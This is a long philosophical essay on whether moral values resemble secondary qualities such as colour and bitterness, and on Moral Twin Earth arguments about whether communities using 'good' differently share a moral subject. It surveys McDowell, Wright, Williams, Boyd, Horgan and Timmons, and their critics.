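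McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, points out that Mackie's target was the idea that a value would move anyone who recognised it, weakness of will aside, and not the absurd idea that it would move anyone who came near it. If values did move those who recognised them in this way, minds from different planets that came to share moral beliefs would also share some motivation.

McDowell (1985), in *Values and Secondary Qualities*, accepted Mackie's description of moral experience but denied that such experience involves a mistake. He thought Mackie had modelled objective values on primary qualities. On that model, values would have to exist independently of human sensibility and yet be intrinsically connected to the human will, which is hard to understand. But nobody is puzzled that red things look red to people, since looking red to people is part of what it is to be red. If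 a connection with human concern is part of what it is to be good, the link between goodness and motivation need not be puzzling either.

Simon Blackburn, whose expressivism descends from Hume's theory, objected that realists treat moral features as the parents of our sentiments, when they are really the children. McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, suggested that the two might be siblings. His example was comedy. People laugh from embarrassment as well as amusement, and perhaps the only way to say which laughs express amusement is to say that they come from finding something funny. If so, neither the funny nor amusement comes first, and a person has to learn about both together.

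This would make comedy hard to study from outside. Aliens without a sense of humour could record every occasion on which humans laugh, but might not be able to tell amused laughs from nervous ones or predict which new jokes would succeed. If moral features are related to our sentiments in the same way, aliens who lacked those sentiments would have the same trouble with kindness and cruelty.

### Responses that a value merits

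McDowell compared values to colours but also distinguished them. A red tile causes people to have a certain experience, whereas something valuable merits a certain response, which means that the response is appropriate or there is good reason for it. He compared value to danger. A harmless spider may frighten people and a colourless, poisonous gas may frighten nobody, but only the gas merits fear.

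Elijah Millgram's objection to the colour comparison shows why McDowell needs the idea of merit. *Red, Riotous and Wrong* (McCauley 2007) describes the objection, which starts from the fact that people's reactions fade with repetition. A joke that is hilarious at first is no longer funny at the hundredth telling. If wrongness depended on reactions in the same way, the hundredth holocaust would be less wrong than the first, because people would have grown used to them. McCauley replies that defenders of the comparison rely on the responses of a virtuous person, whose horror would not fade. A jaded observer's indifference would then be a defect in the observer.

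People can also examine their moral responses and change them. *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* notes that it makes no sense to tell someone to try to see a white object as black, whereas we can urge someone who sees an act as bad to try to see it as good. They may find reasons to change their view, and over time their first reactions to similar acts may change too.

Appealing to merit protects the comparison from Millgram's objection, but a naturalist who adopts McDowell's account must then explain what natural fact makes a response merited. Researchers can measure which responses an act elicits, but these measurements alone do not show which responses it merits. McDowell did not attempt this explanation, since he did not think the sciences set the limits of what is natural.

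### The choice of perceivers

Most response-dependent theories of goodness fit one formula:

x is good if and only if x would elicit (or merit) response R in subjects S under conditions C.

Suppose R is moral approval and C includes calm attention and knowledge of the relevant facts. The formula still does not specify S, the subjects whose approval counts. Yates's *Response-Dependence* (2008) and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discuss several candidates for S, with very different implications for other minds.

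On one version of the view, the subjects are normal humans, whoever is normal at the time, so goodness is a fact about human psychology. Aliens could discover it by putting people in the right conditions and recording what they approve of, without sharing the approval. But anything humans came to approve of would then become good. Blackburn objected that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, "it just means that everybody has deteriorated".

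Many philosophers avoid this result by specifying humans as they actually are, and they treat colour the same way. If an operation on our eyes made grass look red to everyone, the grass would still be green on this version, because it would still look green to anyone with the eyes we actually have. Similarly, cruelty to animals would still be wrong if everyone came to enjoy it, because it would still repel anyone with the feelings people actually have now.

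Fixing the standard in this way protects it from future changes, but critics can still call it arbitrary. Aliens could use their own word "good" for whatever wins the approval of aliens as they actually are. Suppose they approve of abandoning their weakest children. They would call this good and humans would call it bad, and both would speak truly because they would be talking about different dispositions. Sean Holland raised this kind of objection by extending the Moral Twin Earth argument to response-dependent theories.

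Railton's *Red, Bitter, Good* (1998) gave a different reason not to fix the standard to present-day humans. In Yates's simplified version of his example, people in the future reproduce by cloning and no longer value biological kinship. Ed is a clone of Ethan, although neither knows it, and they share a taxi with a stranger called Bill. Ed would find a conversation with Bill more fulfilling. If the responses of present-day people set the standard, it may be better for Ed to talk to Ethan, and people in Ed's time have become blind to the value of kinship. It seems more reasonable to say that kinship no longer matters for people like them.

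A theorist who wants a single standard for every species can let S be any suitable perceiver, but the result depends on what "suitable" means. If it means "able to recognise what is good", the formula is true but uninformative, like defining a square as something that looks square to people who can recognise squares. If it means something we could check without first knowing what is good, such as being well informed and consistent, it is an open question whether all suitable perceivers would approve of the same things. Also requiring sympathy makes agreement more likely, but only by excluding minds that lack it. If we select perceivers because they resemble us, their agreement is not independent evidence of a single standard for every species.

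Only the last of these versions offers distant minds a common standard for their own conduct. All of them fit awkwardly with the naturalist realist's claim that moral facts are stance-independent. If the standard is humans as they actually are, goodness still depends on the attitudes people have, though not on any they might adopt later. Yates therefore calls response-dependence a "qualified realism".

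### Who is right about a bitter chemical?

In 1931 the chemist Arthur Fox was working with a powder called phenylthiocarbamide, or PTC, when some of it blew into the air. A colleague complained of its bitter taste, but Fox could taste nothing, even when he put some on his tongue. Geneticists later found that the difference depends mainly on a gene for one of the tongue's bitter receptors. About seven people in ten find PTC bitter, although the proportion varies between populations.

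Whether PTC is really bitter depends on which perceivers the formula for bitterness mentions. Fox and his colleague did not disagree because either of them was careless, ill or imagining things.

Suppose an island has 700 people who can taste PTC and 300 who can't. If something is bitter when it tastes bitter to most humans there, PTC is bitter, and the non-tasters are missing a fact about it. Suppose the tasters then have fewer children, and after several generations only 100 of the 1,000 islanders can taste PTC. By the same rule, PTC is now tasteless, and the 100 tasters are suffering from an illusion. Yet neither PTC nor the tasters' experience of it has changed. When the two groups were equal in number, the rule didn't determine whether PTC was bitter.

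The islanders could instead base the standard permanently on how things tasted to the original population. PTC would then remain bitter even if everyone on the island eventually found it tasteless. But if another island had started with a non-tasting majority and fixed its standard the same way, PTC would always be tasteless there. It is hard to see why either island's history should settle what PTC is like.

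The most natural answer is that PTC is bitter to some people and tasteless to others. If the proportions change, only the sizes of the two groups change. Aliens with no tongues could accept this answer too, and could learn to predict from someone's DNA whether PTC would make that person grimace. They would know all this without knowing what bitterness tastes like or having any reason to avoid it.

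This answer makes agreement easy by removing the dispute. In *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value*, Wright (2021) describes the problem with a dish of stewed mushrooms that John calls delicious and Sara says is not. If John means that the dish suits his taste and Sara means that it does not suit hers, both can be right, and it is unclear what they disagree about. People may accept this about mushrooms, but few would accept that slavery was right to slaveholders and wrong to abolitionists, with nothing more to discuss. Nor would slavery have become wrong because the number of abolitionists grew.

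Railton nevertheless thinks that goodness resembles bitterness more than redness. The comparison is plausible for what is good for a particular person or group, since a quiet evening can be good for one person and dull for another. It is much less plausible when the question is whether one person may own another.

A naturalist can point out that although the taste of PTC varies between people, it is also poisonous, and a laboratory can measure the dose that kills a rat. Tasters and non-tasters can therefore agree about whether a plant is poisonous even if they disagree about its taste. Bitterness probably evolved as a warning of poisons, which is one reason many animals reject bitter food. Herbivores tolerate more of it because they could not get enough to eat if they refused every bitter plant. If moral feelings are also imperfect signs of something else, such as harm to human needs, minds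 with different feelings could agree about what those feelings indicate. But goodness would then be like toxicity, and the comparison with colour would describe only how humans usually notice goodness.

### Williams on why investigators agree

Bernard Williams thought science could hope for a kind of agreement that ethics could not. In *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978) he introduced the absolute conception of the world, a description that investigators very different from us could also reach, because it depends as little as possible on anyone's particular faculties. It would include wavelengths but not the look of red. It would also explain how creatures' faculties lead them to see the world as they do, so that scientists without eyes could explain why grass looks green to humans.

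Williams applied the idea to ethics in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). When scientists agree, the best explanation may be that their inquiries led them to an answer that represents how things are. Williams thought there was no coherent hope of this for ethics, at least at a high level of generality. He accepted that people might all come to share one ethical outlook, perhaps because one culture had spread across the world, but he thought the way things are would not explain their agreement.

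He allowed for some ethical knowledge. Members of a close-knit society may use a word such as "cowardly" or "blasphemous", which both describes an act and evaluates it. They may apply the word accurately and correct each other's mistakes, and so know that a certain act was cowardly. But they agree partly because they share a way of life in which the word has a use. A visitor with a different way of life might learn to predict how they use the word but see no reason to use it.

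Colour words, like ethical ones, might be of no use to aliens. Williams argued that a scientific account of colour vision still supports our confidence in it, by explaining how human eyes gather information about surfaces and why people with normal sight agree. He found no account that would do the same for a whole ethical outlook. The most promising candidate was a theory of human nature that showed one kind of ethical life to be best for human beings. He considered this project intelligible but unlikely to succeed, because human nature seems compatible with many ways of living.

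McDowell rejected the assumption that reality contains only what appears in the absolute conception. A description that leaves out everything visible only from a particular point of view may be very useful, but it does not follow that what it leaves out is less real. He also offered another explanation of ethical agreement, which is that people could reach it because there were better reasons for one view than for another. Such agreement would be more than "a mere coincidence of subjectivities", as he called the agreement there would be if everyone in the world came to prefer the same flavour of ice cream. In mathematics, too, people agree that a proof is valid because they follow the reasoning, without any physical object having to cause their agreement.

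The comparison with colour is a good reply to the charge that ethical truth is an illusion, but it gives little support to the idea that distant minds would discover that truth. McDowell thought people assess moral reasons from within the outlook their upbringing gave them. He accepted that someone who is right about an ethical question may be unable to persuade everyone, and that a person who fails to see the force of a good argument may not be to blame. Creatures with no comparable upbringing might, through no fault of their own, fail to see the force of the arguments for nearly all human ethics.

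Hilary Putnam argued, against Williams's picture of science, that investigators need not all converge on a single description, because different theories can describe the same facts equally well. One geometer can treat points as basic objects and another can define them as limits of ever smaller regions, and no experiment will show that either is wrong. Putnam also argued that scientists could not choose between theories without relying on values such as simplicity and coherence. If relying on values prevented a judgment from describing the world, science would not describe it either.

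Williams's contrast can still hold despite much of this. Investigators who use different geometries can translate between them and make the same predictions, so they still agree in a way that matters. Almost any creature that wanted to predict events would need the values that guide scientists, but it is not obvious that it would also need kindness or fairness. Boyd's theory answers Williams more directly. If human goods do form a single cluster, facts about human needs could explain why investigators came to agree about it.

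Response-dependent theories also face what Yates calls the missing explanation argument. Johnston noticed that people ordinarily say a tile is disposed to look red to them because it is red. But if being red is just being disposed to look red, this means that the tile is disposed to look red because it is disposed to look red. Similarly, "people are disposed to approve of honesty because it is good" would explain nothing if being good were just being disposed to win their approval. Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit replied that the disposition can still explain why something looks red on a particular occasion, as fragility explains why a glass broke when it fell. Others doubt that dispositions cause anything. If they don't, goodness could not explain even a single act of approval, and this kind of realism would have no answer to Harman's challenge about the burning cat.

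### Wright's tests

Crispin Wright tried to replace these loose comparisons with exact tests. He began with a conditional, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out for colour:

If optimal conditions obtain, then (x is red if and only if S judges that x is red).

The order of the clauses matters. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room, and it turns green whenever someone switches on the light. People would judge it to be green in the light, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that it was green in the dark. Wright avoided this mistake by making the conditional apply only when the light is already on.

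Both sides of the Euthyphro dispute could accept a conditional of this form. Wright therefore proposed four conditions that it must meet before we can conclude that people's best judgments determine the facts:

1. Anyone who has the concept can know by reflection alone that the conditional is true.
2. The optimal conditions are substantial. They cannot merely require "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
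3. The optimal conditions do not presuppose any facts about which things have the property.
4. Nothing explains why the conditional meets the other requirements better than the hypothesis that best judgments determine the facts.

Wright thought colour passes the test but shape fails. The optimal conditions for judging colour include daylight, normal eyesight and attention, and we can check for these without knowing what colour anything is. To judge an object's shape by eye, a person usually has to look at it from several positions, and this works only if its shape stays the same in the meantime, which is already a fact about its shape. Several observers could look at it simultaneously from different sides, but measurements with rulers and protractors would still override their judgements. We discovered empirically that careful looking agrees with measurement, so nobody could know this just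 by having the concept of a square.

Wright's moral example is the judgment that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. The best judge of the remark would know what Jones intended and could foresee, would make no factual or logical errors, and would give the matter full attention. But a callous person could meet all these conditions and still see nothing wrong, so Wright had to add that the judge is morally suitable, with the right principles or feelings. This condition presupposes moral facts and comes close to requiring that the judge get the answer right, so morality fails the tests for substance and independence. Colour doesn't raise the same problem, because we can identify a person with normal eyesight without settling any question about colour.

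Wright also denied that moral qualities are primary. An object's shape affects how it moves, what it fits into and how it feels, and evolution can explain why people are good at judging it. He could find no comparable variety in the effects of moral qualities and no comparable explanation of how people detect them. He concluded that morality fits neither model.

The two halves of this conclusion are not equally secure. McDowell can accept that only a moral judgment can identify a good judge, since he never meant to explain values in non-moral terms, but then the comparison with colour cannot show how minds without our outlook would identify good judges. The claim that moral qualities are not primary is more open to dispute, because Boyd described goods that promote each other and an evolved ability to recognise human needs, which is what Wright thought was missing. The tests themselves are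 also open to some doubt. Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, argues that Wright's defence of a response-dependent account of intention would also make shape response-dependent, although Wright used shape as his standard example of the opposite.

### Should a realist give up the comparison?

López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that McDowell cannot both defend realism and answer Mackie, because the "we" on whose responses values depend can be understood in two ways. If values depend on our responses as we actually are, they stay fixed when people change, which suits a realist. But people in other possible circumstances might feel nothing for them, so the link between value and motivation that puzzled Mackie would be an accident of human psychology, and McDowell would not have explained it. If values depend instead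 on whatever responses people have in each set of circumstances, the link is secure but the values vary with the people, which threatens realism.

McDowell replied that in both claims "we" has to mean people as they are, including whatever capacities they need to recognise value. The fact that we might have lacked these capacities no more threatens the reality of values than the fact that we might have been colour-blind threatens the reality of colours. His reply is consistent, but it limits the connection with motivation to those who already have the right capacities. An alien that lacked them would be blind to value rather than a counterexample to McDowell's theory, and the theory gives no reason to expect the alien to become less blind.

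Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, concludes that realists should give up response-dependence. He considers some of the best-known objections to it inconclusive but thinks there are other good reasons to reject it, and he recommends what he calls a primary account of moral qualities. This account is more favourable to the discovery of common values, because minds with different feelings could learn the same moral facts in different ways, as sight and touch both reveal that a block is a cube. But realists who adopt it can no longer use human sensibility to explain why moral facts motivate people, so they have to answer Mackie in some other way or accept that a mind could know these facts and not care.

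McGinn, in *Primary and Secondary Values*, proposes that some values are primary and others secondary. His primary values include the badness of pain, the goodness of happiness and the wrongness of murder and betrayal. His secondary values include chastity, monogamy and the customs of business and sport, which vary with people's attitudes. He writes that it would be unsurprising for an alien civilisation to differ on these secondary values, but surprising to find a group who thought pain was good in itself.

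The division is attractive because few people expect aliens to share customs such as the handshake. But many of McGinn's secondary values resemble conventions more than colours. A society can decide to replace the handshake with a bow, but it can't decide to make grass look red. His primary values also differ in which creatures they can matter to. A solitary animal with no language can be in pain, but promise-keeping can matter only to creatures that make promises.

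McGinn supports the list mainly by appealing to intuition, and says that anyone who denied these truths would show incompetence in moral matters. An alien with different intuitions could say the same about us. He also concedes that primary values may have no causal powers, and compares them to mathematics. If they have none, it is unclear how they could affect the beliefs of distant minds. He does suggest, however, that people believe pain is bad because it is bad, and that anyone can confirm this by feeling it.

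## Thought experiments about communities that use "good" differently

Aliens who called pain good would contradict us only if their word meant the same as ours. If they applied it to anything that makes a creature recoil, a sensible translator would conclude it meant something more like "painful". So we need to know what makes another community's word mean "good" before we can ask whether its members would agree with us about goodness. Naturalists took their best-known answer from the theory of how words like "water" get their meaning, and critics have tested it by imagining communities on other planets.

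### How words get their reference

Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, traces the naturalists' answer back to a debate about names. On an older view, a name refers to whoever fits a description that speakers associate with it, so "Thales" refers to the Greek philosopher who held that everything is water. But if scholars discovered that Thales never held this, they would have learned something about Thales, and the name would not switch to some contemporary who did hold it. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and others argued that a name refers to a person because somebody once gave that person the name and later speakers passed it on.

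Hilary Putnam applied a similar idea to words for natural kinds. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a chemical he called XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart, and people on both would have described what they called "water" in the same way. Putnam thought the word still referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each planet's people had been dealing with.

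Richard Boyd applied the same kind of account to moral words. On his theory, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include roughly reliable ways of recognising clear cases, teaching that passes on mostly true beliefs, and deference to experts. When they are in place, the property causally regulates the use of the word. For example, prospectors have often mistaken pyrite for gold, but gold still regulates our use of "gold" because assayers can tell the two apart and other people defer to them.

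If some natural property regulates "good" in this way, the word can refer to that property even if no competent speaker could define it. Boyd used this point to answer Moore's open question argument. On this theory, two communities can hold opposite views about goodness and still be talking about the same thing, as long as the same property regulates both of their words. If different properties regulate the words, the communities are talking about different things, even if the words seem alike.

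### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons built their best-known objection on this last consequence. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), they call the naturalists' theory "new wave moral semantics" and argue that accepting it is the easy step to relativism.

Moral Twin Earth has the same geography as Earth, and its people speak a language that sounds like English. They use "good", "right" and "wrong" to judge actions, people and institutions. They are usually inclined to act on these judgments and give them special weight when deciding what to do, so a visitor from Earth would naturally translate these words as moral terms.

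In the thought experiment, the two planets differ in which property regulates these words. On Earth it is a consequentialist property, such as producing the greatest total happiness. On Moral Twin Earth it is a duty-based, or "deontological", property, such as conforming to a principle that one could will everyone to follow. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, notes that Horgan and Timmons attribute the difference to temperament, with Twin Earthlings feeling guilt more intensely and sympathy less intensely than Earthlings do.

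Now suppose that killing one innocent person would save many others. An Earthling says this would be right and a Twin Earthling says it would not. The argument, adapted from Geirsson's reconstruction, runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a moral word refers to whatever natural property causally regulates its use in a community.
2. A consequentialist property regulates "right" on Earth, and a duty-based property regulates "right" on Moral Twin Earth.
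3. These are different properties.
4. So the two words refer to different things and differ in meaning.
5. If the words differ in meaning, Earthlings and Twin Earthlings cannot genuinely disagree about what is right.
6. But they can genuinely disagree about what is right.
7. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Horgan and Timmons defend step 6 by comparing the case with Putnam's. An Earthling who insists that the stuff in a Twin Earth lake is H2O will withdraw the objection on learning that "water" there is a word for XYZ, because the dispute was about words. But an Earthling who thinks we should save the greater number will keep her view even after learning that a different property regulates the Twin Earthlings' word. She will think they are making a moral mistake, and they will think the same of her.

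R.M. Hare told a similar story in 1952, long before the causal theory. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals and learns their most general term of praise. He applies it to meek and gentle people, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. Hare thought that the missionary and the cannibals plainly disagree, and that they could not if the word only described people. Horgan and Timmons use their argument for a similar purpose. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014), a reply to them, describes their argument as a defence of noncognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism.

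Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, points out that such stories are easy to tell unfairly. Linguists usually count words with different meanings as different words, like the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. So saying that the people on the other planet use "the word 'right'" already assumes that it means what ours does. A fair description would say only that they have a word, perhaps spelled and pronounced like "right", which they use much as we use ours, and the argument still works with that description.

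The story leaves naturalists with a dilemma. If causal regulation fixes what moral words refer to, the two populations are referring to different properties and have no shared subject on which to converge. Each could know everything about its own property without contradicting the other. If they do share a subject, something other than causal regulation must fix the reference of their words, and naturalists have to say what it is.

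Horgan and Timmons believe they can adapt the argument to almost any naturalist theory. If a theory is too loose, it fails to determine whether "right" refers to a consequentialist property or a duty-based one. If it is strict enough to determine this, they describe another planet where a different property meets the theory's conditions.

### Disagreement without a shared property

Some philosophers accept that the two communities' moral words refer to different properties but deny that this rules out disagreement. Copp (2000), in *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth*, aims only to show that the thought experiment does not refute naturalism. Later discussions credit him with suggesting a distinction between judging what is morally right and judging what to do, all things considered. Suppose one spouse's doctor says that mountain air is best for her, and the other's doctor says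 that sea air is best for him. Both doctors are right, but the couple still have to decide where to spend the summer. Similarly, an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who both speak truly about the properties their own words refer to still disagree about whether to kill one person to save many.

This explains why the argument between the planets would continue. But it also implies that the two sides could know every moral fact on both planets and still have the whole practical question to settle. Most people expect moral facts to help settle it. Copp himself thinks that this kind of naturalism has difficulty explaining the normativity of moral claims, which is their authority over what we do. In *Copping out on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (2000) respond that his efforts only make the view's difficulties more obvious.

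Geirsson objects to step 5 by distinguishing what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to. Suppose that at a party you point out "the man drinking a martini" and say that he is over six feet tall, and I reply that he isn't. The man we are both looking at, Phil, has water in his glass, and the only martini drinker in the room is standing behind him. We disagree about Phil's height even though your phrase does not refer to Phil. Likewise, visitors from Earth could ask for "water" on Twin Earth, receive a glass of XYZ and argue with their hosts about its quality. Geirsson thinks naturalism of Boyd's kind fails, but for reasons other than Horgan and Timmons's argument.

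His examples show that people can disagree while using words with different referents. They work because something in front of both speakers, such as Phil or the glass, settles what they are talking about. A counterpart on Moral Twin Earth is harder to identify. If the visitor uses "right" for the property that regulates the Twin Earthlings' word, she should concede that killing the innocent person does not have it, and if they use "right" for the property that regulates her word, they should concede that the killing does have it. Either way, they have nothing left to argue about unless both are trying to refer to some third thing, which a naturalist would then have to identify.

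David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggest that the dispute is about how to use the word "right". In 1893 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether the tomato was a vegetable, because imported vegetables were taxed and fruit was not. The parties didn't dispute the botany, but they disagreed about how to apply "vegetable" for the tariff. People from the two planets might similarly be disagreeing about which property should be called "right", because much depends on which property has that name.

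But if some fact makes one use of the word better than another, the two populations were really disagreeing about that fact, and a naturalist needs to identify it. If there is no such fact, each population is only trying to get its own way. All these replies may save Boyd's theory from refutation, but they do so by giving up on a moral property that both populations could discover.

### Are judgments about alien speech evidence?

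Dowell questions whether it matters what we find natural to say about Moral Twin Earth. Linguists rely on the judgments competent speakers make about their own language. In Putnam's case, English speakers are using their own word when they decline to call a liquid "water". In Horgan and Timmons's case, they have to judge whether a word in an imaginary community's language, which they do not speak, means the same as one of theirs. Dowell argues that competence in English does not include the ability to do this. Someone can talk competently about elms without knowing which similarities of use would make a word in an unknown language mean "elm".

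She supports this with research on how children learn words. By the end of high school, the average child has learned about sixty thousand words, many after hearing them only once. Blind children learn words as fast as sighted children, although they must be recognising many things in different ways. Children pick up moral words early, and it would be surprising if they needed the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language in the field to master "wrong".

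Dowell also describes a theory of meaning on which these judgments would not count as evidence. Ruth Millikan holds that a word's meaning depends on what has kept people using it. In one of her examples, beavers slap the water with their tails to signal danger. Most of the slaps are false alarms, but a slap still means danger because the other beavers benefit from taking cover only when there is danger. On this theory, whether an alien word and an English word refer to the same thing depends on the history of both words, which ordinary speakers do not know.

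Horgan and Timmons need a reason to trust judgments about foreign words, and Dowell makes it hard to see what that reason could be. But her argument only removes evidence against naturalism, without giving evidence that different communities share a moral subject. She accepts that, on a theory like Millikan's, speakers cannot use two words to disagree if the words track different properties, even if their conversation seems like a disagreement to someone imagining it.

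### A test with one person

Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids Dowell's objection by removing the conversation between communities. After a crash, an astronaut wakes in a hospital on an alien planet. The nurse explains that her species has been observing two almost identical planets and does not know which one the astronaut comes from. On C-Earth, total happiness regulates moral concepts, and after millennia of debate the inhabitants are consequentialists. On D-Earth, treating people as ends in themselves regulates moral concepts, and the inhabitants believe in strict duties. The astronaut's answers to moral questions may not reveal where she is from, because the crash may have scrambled the part of her brain that makes moral judgments.

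The nurse still asks the astronaut whether it would be right to push a fat man off a bridge into the path of a trolley, if that were the only way to stop it from killing five people. The astronaut finds it clear that this would be wrong. Then investigators trace her spaceship to C-Earth. According to the causal theory, her concept of rightness refers to whatever regulates it in her community, so she now has good reason to conclude that pushing the man is right and that her belief that it is wrong is a symptom of her injury. Sinhababu thinks it is natural to respond that the news about her planet doesn't settle whether pushing him is right.

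The same kind of news does settle other questions. Suppose the astronaut had said that water is H2O, and then learned that her beliefs about science were scrambled and that XYZ regulates the use of "water" on her planet. She would accept that water is XYZ. Similarly, if she thought her friend Ben was short and then learned that the person who regulates her use of "Ben" is tall, she would accept that Ben is tall and that she had misremembered him. Defenders of the causal theory must explain why moral words are different.

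Dowell's own model does not obviously avoid this problem. The nurse could tell the astronaut what her community's moral words have tracked while serving the function that kept them in use, but that would also seem to leave the question about the trolley open. Sinhababu adds that Millikan's theory agrees with ordinary judgment about Putnam's case, since according to both, XYZ was never water. If ordinary judgment is right about that case, he sees no reason to distrust it about the astronaut. This point is weaker than the rest of his argument, because a method can be right about water and unreliable about morality. But those who trust the one judgment and dismiss the other now need to explain why.

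Utilitarian readers may find it easy to believe that the astronaut should change her mind, so Sinhababu replaces C-Earth with K-Earth, where "right" applies to killing strangers. Hardly anyone thinks that learning she came from K-Earth should persuade the astronaut to approve of killing them. A causal theorist might object that readers are judging the case with their own word "right", which presumably has nothing to do with killing strangers. But readers also judge the water case with their own word, and in that case they base their answer on the astronaut's origins.

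Sinhababu's other case, Grim Arc, takes its name from Martin Luther King's remark that the arc of the moral universe bends toward justice. In it, you live on a planet like ours and hope that its old hierarchies of race, sex and class are fading. Then politicians who celebrate those hierarchies start winning elections, and you wonder whether concern for everyone's happiness was only a brief exception. The causal theory implies that if sexism, classism and racism turned out to be the strongest influences on the word "right" over the whole of history, they would be right. Boyd limits his theory to "nondegenerate" cases and might exclude this one. But people's statements could fit a racist property more and more closely over time, so he would need a reason to call the case degenerate other than its morally appalling result.

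*The 2-D Argument Against Metaethical Naturalism* (2016) makes a related point using two-dimensional semantics, a theory that distinguishes two ways of considering a possible world. If a world with XYZ in its lakes turns out to be our own, water is XYZ. If that world is only a way things might have been, it contains no water, because water is H2O. So whether XYZ counts as water depends on which world we take to be actual. Our judgments about what is good or right do not seem to depend on this. Torturing someone for fun is wrong in a world where people praise it, whether we suppose that world to be ours or merely possible. If moral words worked like "water", our judgment would change with what we supposed.

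### What else could fix the reference?

Other naturalists try to show that the two populations are talking about the same thing. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen thinks that Horgan and Timmons overlooked a condition in Boyd's theory. For a word to refer to a property, Boyd requires the property to influence how people use the word in a way that gives them enough knowledge of the property for their beliefs about it to improve over time, at least when bias and self-interest do not interfere.

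Väyrynen considers two ways the story of the planets could continue. In one, further reasoning makes the two populations' views converge, either on one population's view or on a third. It is then very likely that the same property was regulating both words all along, and that the populations had rival theories of it. Boyd interprets past disputes about slavery and the divine right of kings this way. Similarly, he thinks Newton's followers were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time.

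In the other continuation the populations never come together, even without bias or bad luck. Väyrynen argues that the planets cannot then be as similar as the story suggests. They cannot share all of the following:

- They use the word for the same practical purposes.
- Their initial beliefs are close enough to the truth about goodness for further inquiry to improve them.
- Their methods for finding out about goodness are roughly equally reliable.

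If the populations shared all of these, their beliefs would approach the same truths. So they must differ in at least one of these ways, and Väyrynen thinks that whichever it is, we lose confidence that their words refer to the same property. If their practical purposes differ, for example, we have less reason to translate the word as "good". If one population's methods are unreliable about goodness, they may be reliable about something else, which he calls "quoodness".

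The two populations may also agree more at the start than the story suggests. There is no XYZ on Earth and no H2O on Twin Earth, but acts that maximise happiness and acts that respect duties are common on both planets, and many acts do both. Both populations would probably call it good to keep a promise to a sick friend, for example. Väyrynen argues that even if they learned to classify all these shared cases correctly and went on disagreeing about the rest, they would not fully agree about the shared cases. One population would say that keeping the promise would no longer be good if it made people less happy overall, and the other would deny it. He treats such differences as signs that the populations hold rival theories of the same property.

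Väyrynen has a good answer to critics who ignore Boyd's condition, but part of it depends on assuming realism. His claim that equally careful populations with equally good starting points would converge assumes that there is a truth about goodness for them to approach. Horgan and Timmons can reply that two thoughtful societies that never agree are exactly what we ordinarily imagine as a deep moral disagreement, and that we feel no less sure that they disagree when told that it will last forever. Väyrynen also accepts that at most one of the permanently divided populations is on track to discover moral goodness, but each will believe that it is the one. In the version where the populations agree, they do so because Väyrynen supposes that they do, so it is not evidence that real ones would.

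Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson proposed in 2016 that some properties attract reference, building on an idea of the philosopher David Lewis. Everything people have ever said about green things fits both the property of being green and the property of being green until the year 3000 and blue afterwards. Our past use of "green" does not settle which one the word refers to, yet it obviously refers to the first. Lewis explained this by proposing that some properties mark real similarities between things, and that a word tends to refer to such a property even when an artificial alternative fits its use equally well. Philosophers call the favoured properties "natural" in a special sense, or "elite", and call this kind of theory reference magnetism.

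If one moral property is far more elite than its rivals, the word "right" could refer to it on both planets, even if each planet's use of the word fits some other property slightly better. The two populations would then disagree about the same subject, and at least one of them would be wrong. The theory also handles the astronaut's case well, because "right" would refer to the same property whether she came from C-Earth or D-Earth. Sinhababu reports that Dunaway and McPherson trace the trouble with the causal theory to the large role it gives a community's environment.

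A naturalist who adopts this solution has to explain why there is only one strong magnet near our use of "right". Maximising happiness and respecting duties are both complicated properties, and it isn't obvious that either marks a deeper similarity than the other. Elite properties might be those that figure in good scientific explanations, but Harman doubted that rightness figures in any. Magnetism may also make moral knowledge harder to acquire. On Boyd's theory, a word can refer to a property only if its users have some ability to find out about it. But if a magnet is strong enough to fix a word's reference against a whole planet's usage, the inhabitants could be talking about something they mostly misjudge, with no mechanism to correct them.

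Freiman looks for the common subject in human nature. He starts from Geach's comparison of "good" with "large". On Freiman's account, a good lion is one that functions well as a lion. If ethologists on Moral Twin Earth believed good lions have weak jaws and dull claws, ethologists on Earth could tell them they were wrong, provided lions live the same way on both planets. Both groups would mean the same thing by "good lion", and the way lions live would make at least one group mistaken. Freiman says the same of "good human being". If people on both planets have the same characteristic way of functioning, they are talking about the same thing, and their dispute is real.

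Freiman concedes that the answer changes if the two populations differ greatly. The difference in guilt and sympathy that Horgan and Timmons describe may not matter, since people on Earth also vary in how strongly they feel these emotions. But suppose Twin Earthlings had evolved to be more like worker ants that can reason, so that they did not favour their own relatives, cared little for their own lives or pleasures, and aligned their interests entirely with the group's. Freiman accepts that a good member of this species would differ from a good human, as a good elephant differs from a good lion. He points out that naturalists never claimed that the moral facts stay the same when the natural facts change.

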